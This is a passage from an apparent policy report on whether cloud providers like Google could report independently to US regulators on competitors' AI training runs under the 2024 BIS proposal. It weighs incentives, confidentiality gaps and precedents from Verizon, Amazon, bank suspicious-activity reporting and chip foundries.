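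Under § 7.302(e)(3) of the 2024 proposal, a provider's Customer Identification Program would also have had to include ways of keeping records from outsiders and from employees "without a need-to-know". The U.S. Department of Commerce applied this to all records kept under the rules, which would seem to include reports on AI training. The clause limited who could see the records, but not what those people could do with them. If Google wanted an expert opinion on whether a customer's workload was a large training run, an engineer from the Gemini team might have had a legitimate need to know, and she would still have remembered what she saw when she went back to planning Gemini.

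The clause also had an exception for sharing "threat information" with other US providers and industry groups. BIS presumably meant hackers' methods, but a developer's account of how someone stole its model weights could also count. Google might then have been free to pass that account to Amazon and Microsoft, which also compete with the developer.

The exemption for providers with an approved abuse-deterrence programme created a more serious gap. It covered all of § 7.302, including the need-to-know clause, so an exempt Google would still have collected competitors' plans for its reports, but without the legal duty to keep them from employees who didn't need them. BIS probably didn't intend this, and could have fixed it by moving the clause to the section on AI reports.

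### The reply that Google already knows

Google could answer that it would learn little from a reporting rule. It supplies the chips, and large customers have to discuss their plans with it anyway to get capacity. Some developers may already tell their cloud partners more under their contracts than BIS asked for.

This answer is right about the number of operations in a run done entirely on Google's chips. Google would calculate that number from its own billing records, which the use test doesn't cover. A rule that required only the customer's name and an estimate of how much computing it used would give Google hardly anything new to misuse.

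The answer is much weaker for plans and security incidents, especially those of a developer that has no partnership with Google. The developers in the FTC's study received investment, technical help and discounted computing from their partners, and they could bargain over what to share in return. A developer that only rents chips can keep its launch plans from Google. Under the 2024 proposal, a foreign developer would have had to answer Google's questions or get its computing elsewhere, because Google couldn't have filed a complete report without the answers.

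Reporting can make facts Google already has more useful by bringing them together. Google's billing staff, sales staff and data-centre engineers each know part of what a customer is doing. If Google used the kind of classification software that Heim and colleagues describe, the software might analyse only data already in Google's logs but would produce a new conclusion, perhaps that a customer is halfway through the largest training run it has ever attempted. They also warn that analysing some kinds of technical records could expose details of the customer's own data.

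The proposal would also have required Google to keep some information for longer. Google Cloud retains most types of Service Data for no more than 180 days, although it keeps payment records for years. It would have had to keep the log of when a foreign customer managed its account, and from which IP addresses, until two years after the account was last in use. After a few years, that log would have shown which offices a competitor's engineers worked from and when they were busiest.

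Reporting would most clearly have given Google new information about developers that rent TPUs through a foreign reseller. Without the reports, Google would know how many chips the reseller had taken, but not necessarily who was using them or why. Under the 2024 proposal, the reseller's report to the government would have gone through Google, including the dates of the developer's training run and a list of its security breaches. Google would have received this information even if the developer had used a reseller to keep its plans from Google.

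## Whether a provider would report accurately

Even if a cloud provider kept a competitor's plans away from its own researchers, it could still mislead the government about that competitor. It would rarely need to lie, because the 2024 proposal left so many decisions to the provider that it could favour some customers over others and still certify every report honestly.

### What the provider would decide for itself

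Google would have had to report a foreign customer's training once it was aware of a high probability that the model qualified. Suppose a foreign developer rents 20,000 TPUs for three months and won't explain why. A compliance officer could defend reporting it, because a large training run seems highly probable, or not reporting it, because the developer could just as well be running a finished model for its users.

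The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comments on Bureau of Industry and Security* also raises the objection that providers can't see what their customers are doing. The council represents more than 270 American companies that do business in China, including cloud providers. The objection is mostly fair, but it would give a believable excuse to a provider that wanted to keep quiet about a particular customer.

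The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seems to have recognized the difficulty, because it asked commenters which warning signs, if any, should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a covered model. The proposal didn't include a list of these signs. A published list would have made it harder for Google to treat the same order differently depending on who placed it.

The duty also applied to deals that "could result" in a covered model, and almost any rental of several thousand TPUs could. Feldgoise and Dohmen imagine a developer that trains a model several times, exceeding the computing threshold each time, but only the final version has dangerous capabilities. Unless BIS used the computing threshold as its only test, a strict provider might report the first run because it could lead to a dangerous model, while a lenient one might wait until the last run produced evidence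 of danger.

Whether a provider reports a customer near the threshold could depend on how close to peak speed it assumes the chips run. Heim and colleagues assumed 34 percent of peak speed in calculating that 60,000 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in 90 days. At 30 percent, the same chips would perform only 8.8 × 10^25, below a threshold of 10^26. At 40 percent, they would perform 1.2 × 10^26. Readings from the chips would narrow the range, but the proposal didn't require them.

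Heim and colleagues also want providers to estimate how fast a customer's chips can work, not just how much work they have done. A developer that splits a model's training between two providers may never reach the threshold with either, but the speed of its chips would still reveal the training. The U.S. Department of Commerce asked only for the total amount of work, so a provider could skip the speed estimate and miss the customer while still complying.

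Google's choice of which customers to question would matter most. It could ask a competitor detailed questions about every large order and ask nothing of a company it had invested in. It would then know a lot about the competitor and have to report it, while remaining honestly unsure about the other company. The reports as a whole would be biased even though each one was true. Deliberately avoiding the facts counts as knowledge under the BIS definition, but an official would have to prove that the avoidance was deliberate. BIS would also have little chance of noticing the bias without an express power to audit the reports.

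### Reasons to report too little

Customers don't want their cloud company to report them to a government. In their joint letter, CCIA and ten other trade associations warned that the AI reports would undermine trust in American providers. The US-China Business Council expected Huawei and Alibaba to benefit, since they are the largest providers after the American ones. These groups had reason to exaggerate, but Feldgoise and Dohmen, who don't sell cloud services, also thought some developers would leave.

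If customers can choose among American providers, each provider gains by reporting a little less than the others. Without breaking the rule, a provider could become known for reporting only the clear cases, and that would be enough to attract developers who would rather not explain themselves to BIS.

A provider that owns part of a customer has a further reason not to report accurately, because it also loses money if the customer's value falls. Heim and colleagues warned that such close financial ties could lead a provider and customer to collude on false reports. They gave Amazon's partnership with Anthropic as an example, and Google's partnership with Anthropic is now much the same.

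Checking a developer's reports against its provider's records works only if the two companies are independent. If they collude to report one large run as four small ones, the reports will match the records, and officials will have no reason to look further.

A provider that trains its own models might also underreport a competitor's training runs even if it owns no stake in that competitor. If reports showed that training runs were growing much faster than officials had realised, Congress might regulate all large developers, including Google. This motive is weaker than the one an equity stake creates, because a single report would change little.

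Collusion would be risky, though. Conspiring to break the rule would itself have been a violation, and the proposal gave an address where anyone, including a Google employee, could report violations. Another provider might also expose the omission by accident. If a developer split a run between Google and Amazon and only Amazon reported it, BIS could ask why Google hadn't.

The 2024 proposal never took effect, so no provider has filed a training report under it that could be checked for accuracy. Heim and colleagues cite no case of collusion and argue entirely from the companies' incentives. Cloud providers already have to report some other things, such as child sexual abuse material, but this is little evidence of how they would report on an AI developer they compete with or partly own.

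### Reasons to report too much

Reporting a customer could help a provider that competes with it. BIS might ask follow-up questions, which the provider would pass on to the customer, and the customer's engineers would have to spend time answering them. Some of the customer's clients might worry about a supplier that the government was examining. If the customer moved to another cloud, it might lose weeks adapting its software to different chips.

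Under the 2024 proposal, American providers could also have referred a foreign customer to the Secretary of Commerce for special measures, which are orders restricting a customer's access to American cloud services. A referral would have been a poor way to attack an innocent competitor, because before imposing special measures the Secretary would have had to find that the customer had a pattern of using or offering those services for malicious cyber activity, and consult several other departments.

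An ordinary training report would do much less damage. BIS could ask for more information, but Heim and colleagues note that no explicit authority required providers to stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later. The customer could keep training while it answered.

Heim and colleagues expect duties on cloud providers to have little effect on competition, because the duties would cover only a few companies with very large workloads. That is probably right about the cloud market as a whole. But those few companies are the most likely to compete with Google's models, so any effect would fall on them.

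A provider might also over-report out of caution. An honest provider risked a penalty only for failing to report, so it might report every large customer, much as banks file defensive reports. This would waste officials' time but wouldn't favour one customer over another. A more serious failure would be to give partners the benefit of the doubt while reporting competitors.

### When each motive wins

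A provider might have three foreign customers, each with a $1 billion contract for TPUs and each training a model that the provider should report. The first is an AI developer that competes with the provider, which owns 10 percent of it. The second is also a competing AI developer, but the provider owns none of it. The third is a drug company training a large model for its own research. The provider doesn't compete with the drug company or own any of it.

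The following numbers are illustrations, not estimates:

- A report raises the chance of losing the contract by 10 percentage points. The provider makes a 30 percent profit on the contract, so it expects to lose $30 million.
- Each AI developer is worth $50 billion, and a report lowers its value by 1 percent, or $500 million. A 10 percent shareholder loses $50 million.
- The provider's own AI business gains 8 percent of what a competitor loses, or $40 million.
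- The maximum civil penalty for silence is twice the value of the transaction, or $2 billion. Each percentage point of risk therefore costs the provider $20 million.

Reporting pays if:

chance of the maximum penalty × $2 billion + gain from a competitor's loss > lost rental profit + loss on shares

| Customer | Lost rental profit | Loss on shares | Gain from a competitor's loss | Net effect of reporting, before penalties | Chance of a penalty above which reporting pays |
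|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor, partly owned | $30 million | $50 million | $40 million | −$40 million | 2 percent |
| Competitor only | $30 million | None | $40 million | +$10 million | None needed |
| Neither | $30 million | None | None | −$30 million | 1.5 percent |

If the provider thinks it has a 1 percent chance of paying the maximum penalty, it will report only the competitor it doesn't own. If it thinks the chance is 3 percent, it will report all three. The penalty is so large that BIS would have to catch only some offenders, but it can't audit the reports, so it might not catch any.

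With the same numbers, a provider could also gain by reporting too much. Suppose none of the three models quite qualifies, so the provider faces no penalty for not reporting them. It would still gain $10 million by reporting the competitor it doesn't own, but would lose money by reporting either of the others. It would have to be unsure whether the model qualified, because knowingly filing a false report would be a violation.

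These results depend heavily on how much harm a report does. If a report lowered a developer's value by only 0.1 percent, the provider's gain from a competitor's loss would shrink to $4 million. The provider would then prefer not to report any of the three customers, and the risk needed to make it report would be between 1.3 and 1.6 percent in each case. This smaller harm is probably closer to what would have happened under the 2024 proposal, since a report wouldn't have stopped the training. But if Congress later let officials halt a training run based on a report, the provider would have much more to gain from reporting a competitor.

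A shortage of chips would also encourage over-reporting. If the provider could quickly rent a departing customer's TPUs to someone else, the expected loss of profit might fall from $30 million to $3 million. Reporting the competitor it doesn't own would then bring in $37 million. Google could also give the chips to its own researchers.

#### A company like Anthropic

A provider that owns shares in a competing customer may gain or lose by reporting it. Google owns 13.4 percent of Anthropic. Leaving aside rent and penalties, it would gain from a report that hurt Anthropic only if its own business picked up more than 13.4 percent of the value Anthropic lost. That might happen if many of Anthropic's customers switched to Gemini, but OpenAI and others would take some of them, so an outsider can't be sure whether Google would be biased toward reporting or against it.

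The size of the stake also affects how well the penalty works. If Anthropic were a foreign company and a report lowered its value by 1 percent, Google would lose about $1.5 billion on its shares. The maximum penalty for a $1 billion order would be $2 billion, so Google would have to expect roughly a 73 percent chance of paying it for the penalty to match the loss on the shares alone. If BIS treated the whole $121.3 billion contract as the transaction, the maximum would be about $243 billion, and a 0.6 percent chance of paying it would be enough. It is hard to imagine BIS imposing such a fine, and Google would presumably know that.

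Companies consider more than money when making these decisions. An employee who knowingly signed a false report could go to prison for up to five years under the general law against lying to the federal government, and could also face the proposal's own criminal penalties, while any gain on the shares would go to Google. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that deliberate violations could lead to criminal penalties, while unintentional ones would more likely lead to civil penalties. The threat of prosecution is a good reason to expect few outright lies, but it does much less to stop an employee from settling a doubtful case in her employer's favor.

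### Whether rivalry would make a provider more vigilant

The comparison suggests an argument for letting competitors report on each other. When the risk of punishment is low, the provider does not report the drug company, even though its only conflict of interest is the ordinary wish to keep a customer. It does report the competitor, because it has something to gain. US banks mostly had no conflict with their depositors, and few complied with their reporting duty until regulators enforced it.

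A provider that competes with its customers might also report more accurately. Engineers who have trained Gemini know how a large training run uses the chips and would know which questions to ask, so a customer would find it hard to fool them by claiming to be testing several small models. A cloud company that had never trained a model might believe the claim.

If Google also had to report its own training and pay for any safety measures that followed, it would have a legitimate reason to want its competitors to do the same, because a developer that hid its training runs could avoid those costs. Google's self-interest would then support the purpose of the rule, and officials wouldn't have to rely on the company's public spirit.

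This is a serious argument, and it shows that a provider with no AI business wouldn't necessarily report more accurately than Google. But Google would direct its extra vigilance at competitors it didn't own a stake in, and would have good reason to leave its partners alone. Officials who relied on the reports might conclude that small independent developers were doing most of the large training runs, when the biggest ones were taking place at companies partly owned by a cloud provider.

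A developer that expected Google to report it eagerly could instead rent from a provider that had invested in it. Anthropic, for example, already rents computing from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which are all shareholders. The developers still renting from a hostile competitor would mostly be those too small to attract such an investor, and they are less likely to train the most powerful models.

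If a rule covered American developers too, the largest providers might be lenient with each other. Google owns part of Anthropic, which rents computing from Microsoft, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. If OpenAI became a large Google customer, each provider's reports could harm a company in which the other had invested. Even without a secret agreement, both could see that they would be better off reporting only the obvious cases.

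Rivalry would therefore make Google better at finding suspicious training runs among some of its customers, but no fairer in deciding which runs to report. Officials could make good use of a competitor's evidence if they had another way to learn about the customers it didn't report.

### Leaving out the provider's own training

Suppose Google and a foreign developer each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on identical TPUs in the same building. Under the 2024 proposal, Google would have to report the developer's run if the model qualified, but probably not its own.

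The developer would have to disclose its plans and past security breaches through a competitor that disclosed nothing in return, which looks unfair. The developer could avoid the duty by building its own data centre, but only a very rich company can afford one.

However, the proposal mainly disadvantaged foreign developers relative to American ones, because an American developer's run on the same TPUs would ordinarily have gone unreported, as Google's own would. If Congress extended the customer reports to American developers without covering providers' own training, Google would have an advantage over every company that rented its chips.

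Reports that cover only customers would be seriously incomplete if officials want to know who is training the most powerful models, because several leading developers train in their own data centres. Officials would also find it hard to judge whether a foreign developer's training run was unusually large if they couldn't compare it with Google's.

Google's own runs would also help test its estimates. Google has to infer what a customer's chips are doing, but it knows exactly what its own are doing. If it estimated its own runs the same way it estimates its customers', officials could see how large the errors usually were. They could then question an estimate that was much too high for a competitor or much too low for a partner.

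#### The case for separate rules

BIS could reply that a rule about customers has a different purpose from a rule about developers. In § 7.300, the U.S. Department of Commerce aimed to keep foreign persons from using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, and to help law enforcement obtain records about them. Officials may not know who is behind a foreign account or where to find that person, but they know who Google is and can subpoena it. Similarly, a bank has to identify its depositors but doesn't file a customer report on itself.

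This is a good defence of the 2024 proposal as one part of a larger system. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed detailed requirements for the reports that Executive Order 14110 demanded from American developers. The bureau placed these requirements in its regulations on industrial surveys, separate from the rules for cloud customers.

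Even with both rules in force, Google's reports on its own training would have been harder to check than its reports on foreign customers. For those customers, Google would have been a separate company with its own records of their computing. When Google reported on itself, no outside cloud provider would have had records to compare with its report. Heim and colleagues warn that AI companies' reports on themselves may be unreliable because the companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. They recommend spot checks on providers, and see a much greater need to verify providers' compliance if those providers also screen AI developers.

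The argument for separate rules is also weaker now that neither kind of AI report is required, because a future government could bring back one without the other. If it required Google to report only its customers' training, the customer rule's different purpose would explain why Google's own models were left out. But officials would still get no information about those models from the reports, and Google's competitors would still not be treated equally.

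## What happened when other firms held or reported competitors' information

Google has no track record of reporting on competitors' AI training, but other companies have had to handle competitors' secrets or report on their own customers, some for decades. Telephone companies learn in advance which customers a competitor has won from them. Amazon can see how well other shops' products sell on its site. Banks report on their depositors to the Treasury, and chip factories have to vet the companies whose chips they make.

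### Telephone companies and departing customers

Americans who change telephone companies can keep their number. The new company asks the old one to release the number on a certain date, so the old company learns that the customer is leaving while it can still try to keep them.

Under a federal statute, 47 U.S.C. § 222(b), a telecommunications carrier that receives another carrier's confidential information "for purposes of providing any telecommunications service" may use the information only for that purpose, and not for its own marketing.

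Around the summer of 2007, Verizon began using these requests for marketing anyway. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, described how in its 2008 order in *Bright House Networks, LLC v. Verizon California, Inc.* Verizon started with a list, probably updated daily, of everyone whose service it was due to disconnect. It removed people who were moving away, had called Verizon themselves to cancel, or were switching to a Verizon affiliate or a company that resold Verizon's service. That left the customers it was losing to competitors with their own networks, mainly cable companies.

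Verizon contacted these customers by express mail, email or automated call, sometimes within 24 hours of receiving the request. It offered them discounts and American Express reward cards to stay. If a customer agreed, Verizon stopped the transfer and entered a code in the industry's shared database that the new company couldn't override.

Verizon told its sales staff not to look at the competitor's name or mention it to the customer. This did little to protect competitors, because Verizon only needed to know which customers were leaving and when. Removing a developer's name from a report on AI training would have a similar weakness, because the size and end date of a very large run would be useful to a competitor even if it had to guess whose run it was.

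#### The 2008 order

Three cable companies, Bright House, Comcast and Time Warner, complained to the FCC about Verizon in February 2008. In April, the FCC's Enforcement Bureau recommended that the commissioners side with Verizon. According to Next TV's *Court Upholds FCC Customer Retention Order Vs. Verizon*, the commissioners overruled the bureau in June by four votes to one and ordered Verizon to stop immediately.

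Verizon had argued that the information was its own, since it already knew its customers' names and needed the transfer date to disconnect them. The FCC answered that the confidential information was that a competitor had won a particular customer. The cable companies told Verizon this only because they couldn't transfer the customer's phone number otherwise.

But if the customer called Verizon directly to cancel, Verizon could offer her a discount. It could also try to win her back once the transfer was complete. Whether Verizon could use the fact that she was leaving therefore depended on how it had learned it. The use test for a neutral reporting agent similarly distinguishes between what Google knows from its bills and what a customer tells it for a report.

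#### The 2009 appeal

Verizon's best argument was that the statute's wording limited the ban to information that a carrier receives in order to provide its own service. It had received the requests so that the cable companies, not Verizon, could provide telephone service.

In *Verizon California, Inc. v. FCC* (2009), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. agreed that Verizon's reading of the law was the first that comes to mind. It still ruled for the FCC because the agency's reading was reasonable, and courts at that time deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Verizon's reading would have protected companies that resold its service but not those that had built their own networks, the companies Congress most wanted to encourage.

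The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. An agency relying on a similarly unclear ban today would have a harder time in court against a cloud provider.

The court also accepted the FCC's concern about what it called the "two-masters problem". A company that has to carry out a competitor's request shouldn't also be trying to defeat it. Both sides agreed that Verizon didn't make a practice of delaying transfers, but there was evidence that its marketing had introduced errors into them. So a company can work less accurately for its competitors without meaning to, because it's also using the work for another purpose.

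Verizon submitted a study estimating that the offers that the FCC had banned would benefit telephone customers by $75 million to $79 million over five years. The court noted that the FCC hadn't discussed the study but upheld the order, partly because it restricted Verizon only for the short time that a transfer was pending.

#### How far Verizon resembles Google

Verizon held its competitors' information because they had to provide it, just as a foreign developer would have had to give Google its training dates under the 2024 proposal. Verizon used the information commercially as soon as it thought it could.

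But Verizon believed it was acting legally, and the FCC's enforcement staff agreed. The FCC had been telling carriers since 1998 that they couldn't use one another's notices in this way, and it knew of no carrier that had done so before 2007. The case is therefore good evidence that a company will exploit a gap in a ban, but much weaker evidence that it will break a clear ban.

The cable companies could also detect Verizon's use of their information more easily than an AI developer could detect Google's. Verizon sent its letters to people who had just signed up with the cable companies, and its systems notified those companies whenever it persuaded a customer to stay. If Google moved a Gemini launch forward by a month because it knew when a competitor's training run would end, the competitor would see only an earlier launch.

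### Amazon and its sellers' data

Independent shops sell goods on Amazon's website, where they compete with Amazon's own sales. Because Amazon runs the site, it has sales figures that a shop would not show to other competitors.

The European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition law, opened an investigation into Amazon's use of these data in July 2019. It issued formal charges on 10 November 2020, according to its *Commission accepts commitments by Amazon barring it from using marketplace seller data* (2022). The Commission preliminarily found that Amazon dominated the French and German markets for marketplace services to other sellers and was using those sellers' non-public data to guide its own retail decisions.

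An independent shop that stocks a new product risks that nobody will buy it. Amazon could wait to see which products sold well and then sell those itself. SCL's *European Commission consults on Amazon commitments on marketplace seller data* (2022) explains that, in the Commission's view, this distorted competition on the site.

In December 2022, the Commission made Amazon's offer to change its practices legally binding. Amazon promised not to use sellers' non-public data to benefit its own retail business. The promise covers both the well-known brands that Amazon resells and its own-label products, according to *Commission antitrust decision obliges Amazon to give consumers more choice* (2022), a press release from the European consumer organisation BEUC. Amazon had until June 2023 to make the changes.

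Amazon also agreed to stop favouring itself in the "Buy Box", the most prominent offer on a product's page, and in deciding which sellers could use its Prime delivery programme. The Commission evidently thought restricting the data wasn't enough if Amazon could still favour its own products. A cloud provider that allocates scarce chips between itself and its competitors has a similar power.

The data promise applies to Amazon's algorithms as well as its employees, according to RTTNews' *EC Accepts Amazon's Commitments On E-Commerce Marketplace* (2022). Software makes many of Amazon's retail decisions, so a rule that only stopped managers from viewing the data would have missed most of the problem. Google could have the same problem if a program that set prices or allocated chips took in customers' usage records, even if no employee read them.

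#### What the case proves

The Amazon case is weaker evidence of misuse than the Verizon case, because the Commission's findings were preliminary and it closed the case without a final decision that Amazon had broken the law.

A binding promise also doesn't prove that Amazon's behaviour changed. A seller that loses business to a new Amazon product can't easily tell whether Amazon used the seller's private sales figures or just looked at the public best-seller rankings. Someone would have to examine Amazon's internal systems to find out, and the Commission arranged for an independent trustee to monitor compliance.

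Amazon's position is the most similar to Google's everyday cloud business. Both companies run a service that their competitors use, and both learn about those competitors by running it. Amazon did not get its data through a reporting law, so the case concerns the kind of information that the use test leaves out, such as the number of TPUs a customer has ordered. It suggests that regulators can have good reason to restrict that information too.

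European competition law might not apply to Google as easily as it applied to Amazon. The Commission based its case on Amazon's dominance, whereas a developer that dislikes Google's terms can rent chips from Amazon, Microsoft or several smaller companies. The case also took almost three and a half years from the opening of the investigation to the binding promises, and a developer whose plans had leaked to a competitor would have released several more models by then.

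### Banks and suspicious activity reports

American banks must file two main kinds of report on their customers. The first covers cash transactions totalling more than $10,000 in a day, which a bank can identify by adding up the amounts. The second, the suspicious activity report, requires the bank to judge whether a transaction may involve a crime.

Banks and other financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, or about 13,000 a day, in the year to September 2025. That was up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). FinCEN also received 21.5 million cash reports.

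#### Legal protection and secrecy

The Bank Secrecy Act shields banks from civil liability for reporting customers, to encourage them to file reports (FinCEN, 2010). In 2001 Congress made clear that this protection also covers voluntary reports.

The bank is not allowed to tell the customer about the report. A customer who knew might move the money, destroy evidence or flee, as Morrison Foerster's *Banks May Discuss Suspicious Activity With Customers Without Compromising SAR Confidentiality* (2026) points out. Secrecy also makes banks more willing to file. In September 2026, FinCEN and the banking regulators clarified that a bank may still discuss the underlying facts, such as by asking where a deposit came from, even if a well-informed customer would guess why.

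A customer whose bank wrongly reports her may therefore never find out, and would have trouble suing if she did. That is tolerable when the bank has no reason to harm her. Giving cloud providers the same protections would be much more dangerous for AI developers that compete with them, because a provider could report a competitor on weak evidence and never have to explain why.

The case for keeping reports secret is also weaker for AI training than for banking. A money launderer can empty an account in minutes, while a developer might need weeks to move a large training run to another cloud. Under the 2024 proposal, customers would usually have known about a report, because the provider would have had to ask them for some of the information in it.

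#### How high fines can make reports useless

A bank risks a fine if it fails to report a money launderer, but not if it reports an innocent customer. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), the economist Előd Takáts showed that raising the fine can leave officials knowing less, because it pushes the bank to report transactions it doesn't find suspicious.

In his model, the bank pays to monitor a transaction and gets a signal, which is sometimes wrong, that the transaction is suspicious or innocent. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. Officials can't see the signal, only whether the bank filed, and they use this to decide how hard to investigate. If they discover laundering that the bank didn't report, they fine it.

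Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank handles 1,000 transactions, of which 20 are money laundering, and that its signal is right 90 percent of the time. Then 18 of the 20 laundering transactions and 98 of the 980 legitimate ones look suspicious, for a total of 116. The other 884 look innocent, but two of them are laundering.

Monitoring costs the bank $5 per transaction and a report costs $50. Officials have a 5 percent chance of discovering any laundering that the bank doesn't report. It pays to report a transaction that looks innocent if:

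chance that it is laundering × chance that officials discover it × fine > cost of a report

(2 ÷ 884) × 0.05 × fine > $50

This is true for any fine above $442,000. By a similar calculation, the bank won't monitor at all if the fine is below $12,000.

| Fine for missing a case | What the bank reports | Share of reports that involve laundering |
|---|---|---|
| Below $12,000 | Nothing | No reports |
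| $12,000 to $442,000 | The 116 suspicious transactions | 15.5 percent |
| Above $442,000 | All 1,000 transactions | 2 percent |

If the bank reports everything, officials might as well choose transactions at random, just as if it had reported nothing, and they also have 1,000 reports to deal with. As fines rise, prosecutions therefore go up at first and then fall back to where they started.

Takáts concluded that the fine should be lower for serious crimes, because officials investigate these harder and the bank is already more afraid of missing one. In the example, if officials had a 10 percent chance of discovering unreported laundering, the bank would start reporting everything once the fine reached $221,000. He suggested lower fines, or a fee for each report to discourage banks from filing too many.

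#### Evidence for and against the model

Takáts found that American data fitted the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of suspicious activity reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount of laundering stayed about the same. FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks were filing reports whether or not they found anything suspicious.

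This evidence is suggestive but not strong. It consists of a few national trends over less than ten years, and prosecutions can fall for many reasons, including a change in prosecutors' priorities. Takáts himself called the evidence scattered.

Studies of Italian banks disagree. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities then took action, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. But dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, studied Italian reports from 2009 to 2012, after the country began to rely more on banks' judgement, and concluded that banks were probably over-reporting. They also inferred that banks were missing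 fewer real cases, so the extra reports may have had some value.

These results can be consistent. An inspector can look at how a bank makes its decisions and criticise careless reports as well as missing ones, while the fines in Takáts's model apply only to missing reports.

American investigators use the reports. In the 2025 fiscal year, nearly 80 percent of the investigations by the tax service's criminal division had a main subject named in a financial firm's suspicious activity report, according to the IRS (2026). But firms file millions of reports a year, so many suspects will have one on file by chance. A better measure is the share of investigations that began with a report from a bank or other business, which was 11.7 percent. Anthony (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that FinCEN doesn't publish all the data needed to judge whether the system works.

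People the FBI was investigating in five major programmes appeared in about 20,000 of the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, or 0.4 percent. Other agencies also use the reports, so the useful share is higher, but most reports seem to produce nothing useful.

The incentives haven't changed much since Takáts wrote. An expert interviewed by Thomson Reuters had never heard of a financial firm being punished for filing too many reports. FinCEN imposed only three civil penalties in the 2025 fiscal year, but they came to more than $1.3 billion, nearly all of it from TD Bank. Such large penalties for failing to report, even if rare, would lead a cautious bank to file too many reports.

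FinCEN proposed in April 2026 to judge banks' programmes more by their effectiveness. In October, *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) described a continuing debate over whether the proposal would make supervision smarter or weaker.

#### Would cloud providers cry wolf?

The 2024 proposal had the same one-sided penalties, which punished silence but not honest over-reporting.

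Over-reporting would do less harm than it does in banking, though, because so few customers train very large models. Officials can't read 13,000 bank reports a day, but they could read 50 reports a year on AI training, even if half were about companies running finished models. BIS would have a problem like FinCEN's only if it set the threshold very low or took literally its proposal to cover any deal that "could result" in a large model.

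A fixed threshold would also make an AI report more like a bank's cash report, which officials can check afterwards against the bank's records. Takáts's model depends on officials being unable to reconstruct what the bank knew when it decided. A cloud provider's bills would still show how many chips a customer had used and for how long, but not what its staff had heard about the customer's plans.

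Banks rarely report on competitors, so their example shows only how fear of the regulator affects a company's reporting. A cloud provider might also want to hurt a customer it competes with, or to protect the value of shares it owns in that customer.

### Chip foundries

A foundry is a factory that makes chips designed by other companies. The largest, Taiwan's TSMC, doesn't sell chips of its own design and has long used this as a selling point. Samsung and Intel make chips for other companies and also sell their own.

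In January 2025, BIS issued a due-diligence rule to stop Chinese companies from getting foundries to make AI chips for them under false pretences. A foundry must presume that any advanced logic chip is a data-centre AI chip, and so may need an export licence, unless it can show otherwise. It can do this by showing that the designer is on BIS's list of approved companies. In some cases, it could instead attest that the finished chip would have fewer than 30 billion transistors. Foundries must also vet certain designers that aren't on the list and report their dealings with those designers to BIS.

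The November 2026 rule made the presumption harder to overcome. Morrison Foerster explains that it narrowed the options for foundries, and for the companies that package and test finished chips, when the designer is neither approved nor authorised. The remaining options depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A foundry therefore has to look more closely at who owns its customers, as a cloud provider now does for customers of its foreign data centres.

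This rule is in some ways the closest precedent, because the same agency wrote it, it concerns AI chips, and it can make Samsung or Intel report on a company whose chips compete with theirs. In doubtful cases, a foundry with its own products could also be stricter with a competitor than with a large customer it didn't compete with. That might delay the competitor's chip while a licence was sought.

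But the reports to BIS probably give a foundry little new information to misuse. A foundry needs the design to make a chip, so a customer has to trust Samsung with its most valuable secrets long before Samsung reports anything. A customer that doesn't trust Samsung can go to TSMC, if TSMC has capacity. A cloud provider usually knows much less about its customers' work, so requiring it to question them would give it more new information.

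A foundry's mistakes are also easier to catch than a cloud provider's, because anyone with the right equipment can look inside a chip years after the foundry vouched for it. In 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, although US export rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. Nobody can tell exactly how much computing a training run used by inspecting the resulting model, and the developer may never release it.

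### What carries over to cloud providers

The Verizon case gives reason to doubt that caution would keep Google from using competitors' information. Verizon was subject to a statute but used the information anyway because it thought the wording allowed it. The terms on which Google collects customers' usage records are at least as easy to interpret broadly. A clear legal ban would probably prevent most deliberate misuse, but any that continued might never be discovered by anyone outside the provider.

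Over-reporting looks like the smaller danger. It has overwhelmed bank regulators because there are so many transactions and suspicion is subjective, and BIS could avoid both problems with a high, fixed threshold. Such a threshold wouldn't stop a provider from favouring some customers when deciding whom to question. The foundry rule is the only one of these precedents that can require companies to report on their competitors to a government, and it is less than two years old.

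Verizon stopped when the FCC ordered it to, and Amazon made its promises after the European Commission had charged it. Few US banks complied with the Bank Secrecy Act's early reporting requirements until the Bank of Boston was penalized. Enforcement mattered in all of these cases, but its speed varied. The FCC took about four months from complaint to order, because the cable companies knew what Verizon was doing and a specific statute covered it. The European Commission had to build a case about Amazon's dominance and internal use of data, and took more than three years.

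The cable companies could complain because they could see what was happening to them. Bank-style secrecy would keep an AI developer from seeing what was happening to it, even though the developer would be the most likely to notice that a report about it was false or that its provider seemed to know too much. If BIS copied the banking rules to protect its investigations, it would need another way to discover a provider's misconduct.

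## Ways to make the reporting independent

A government that wanted Google to report on its competitors could limit what Google does with their information, reduce how much of it Google has, or bring in outsiders to check Google's work. Most of these remedies help with only one or two of the three tests, and they range from paying a few salaries to breaking up the company.

### Restricting use inside Google

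The need-to-know clause in the 2024 proposal, § 7.302(e)(3), was a modest start, but it is debatable whether it covered the AI training reports or only the identity checks. The clause applies to records "created and maintained pursuant to this subpart", which also contains the section on training reports. But the clause appears in a paragraph about identity records.

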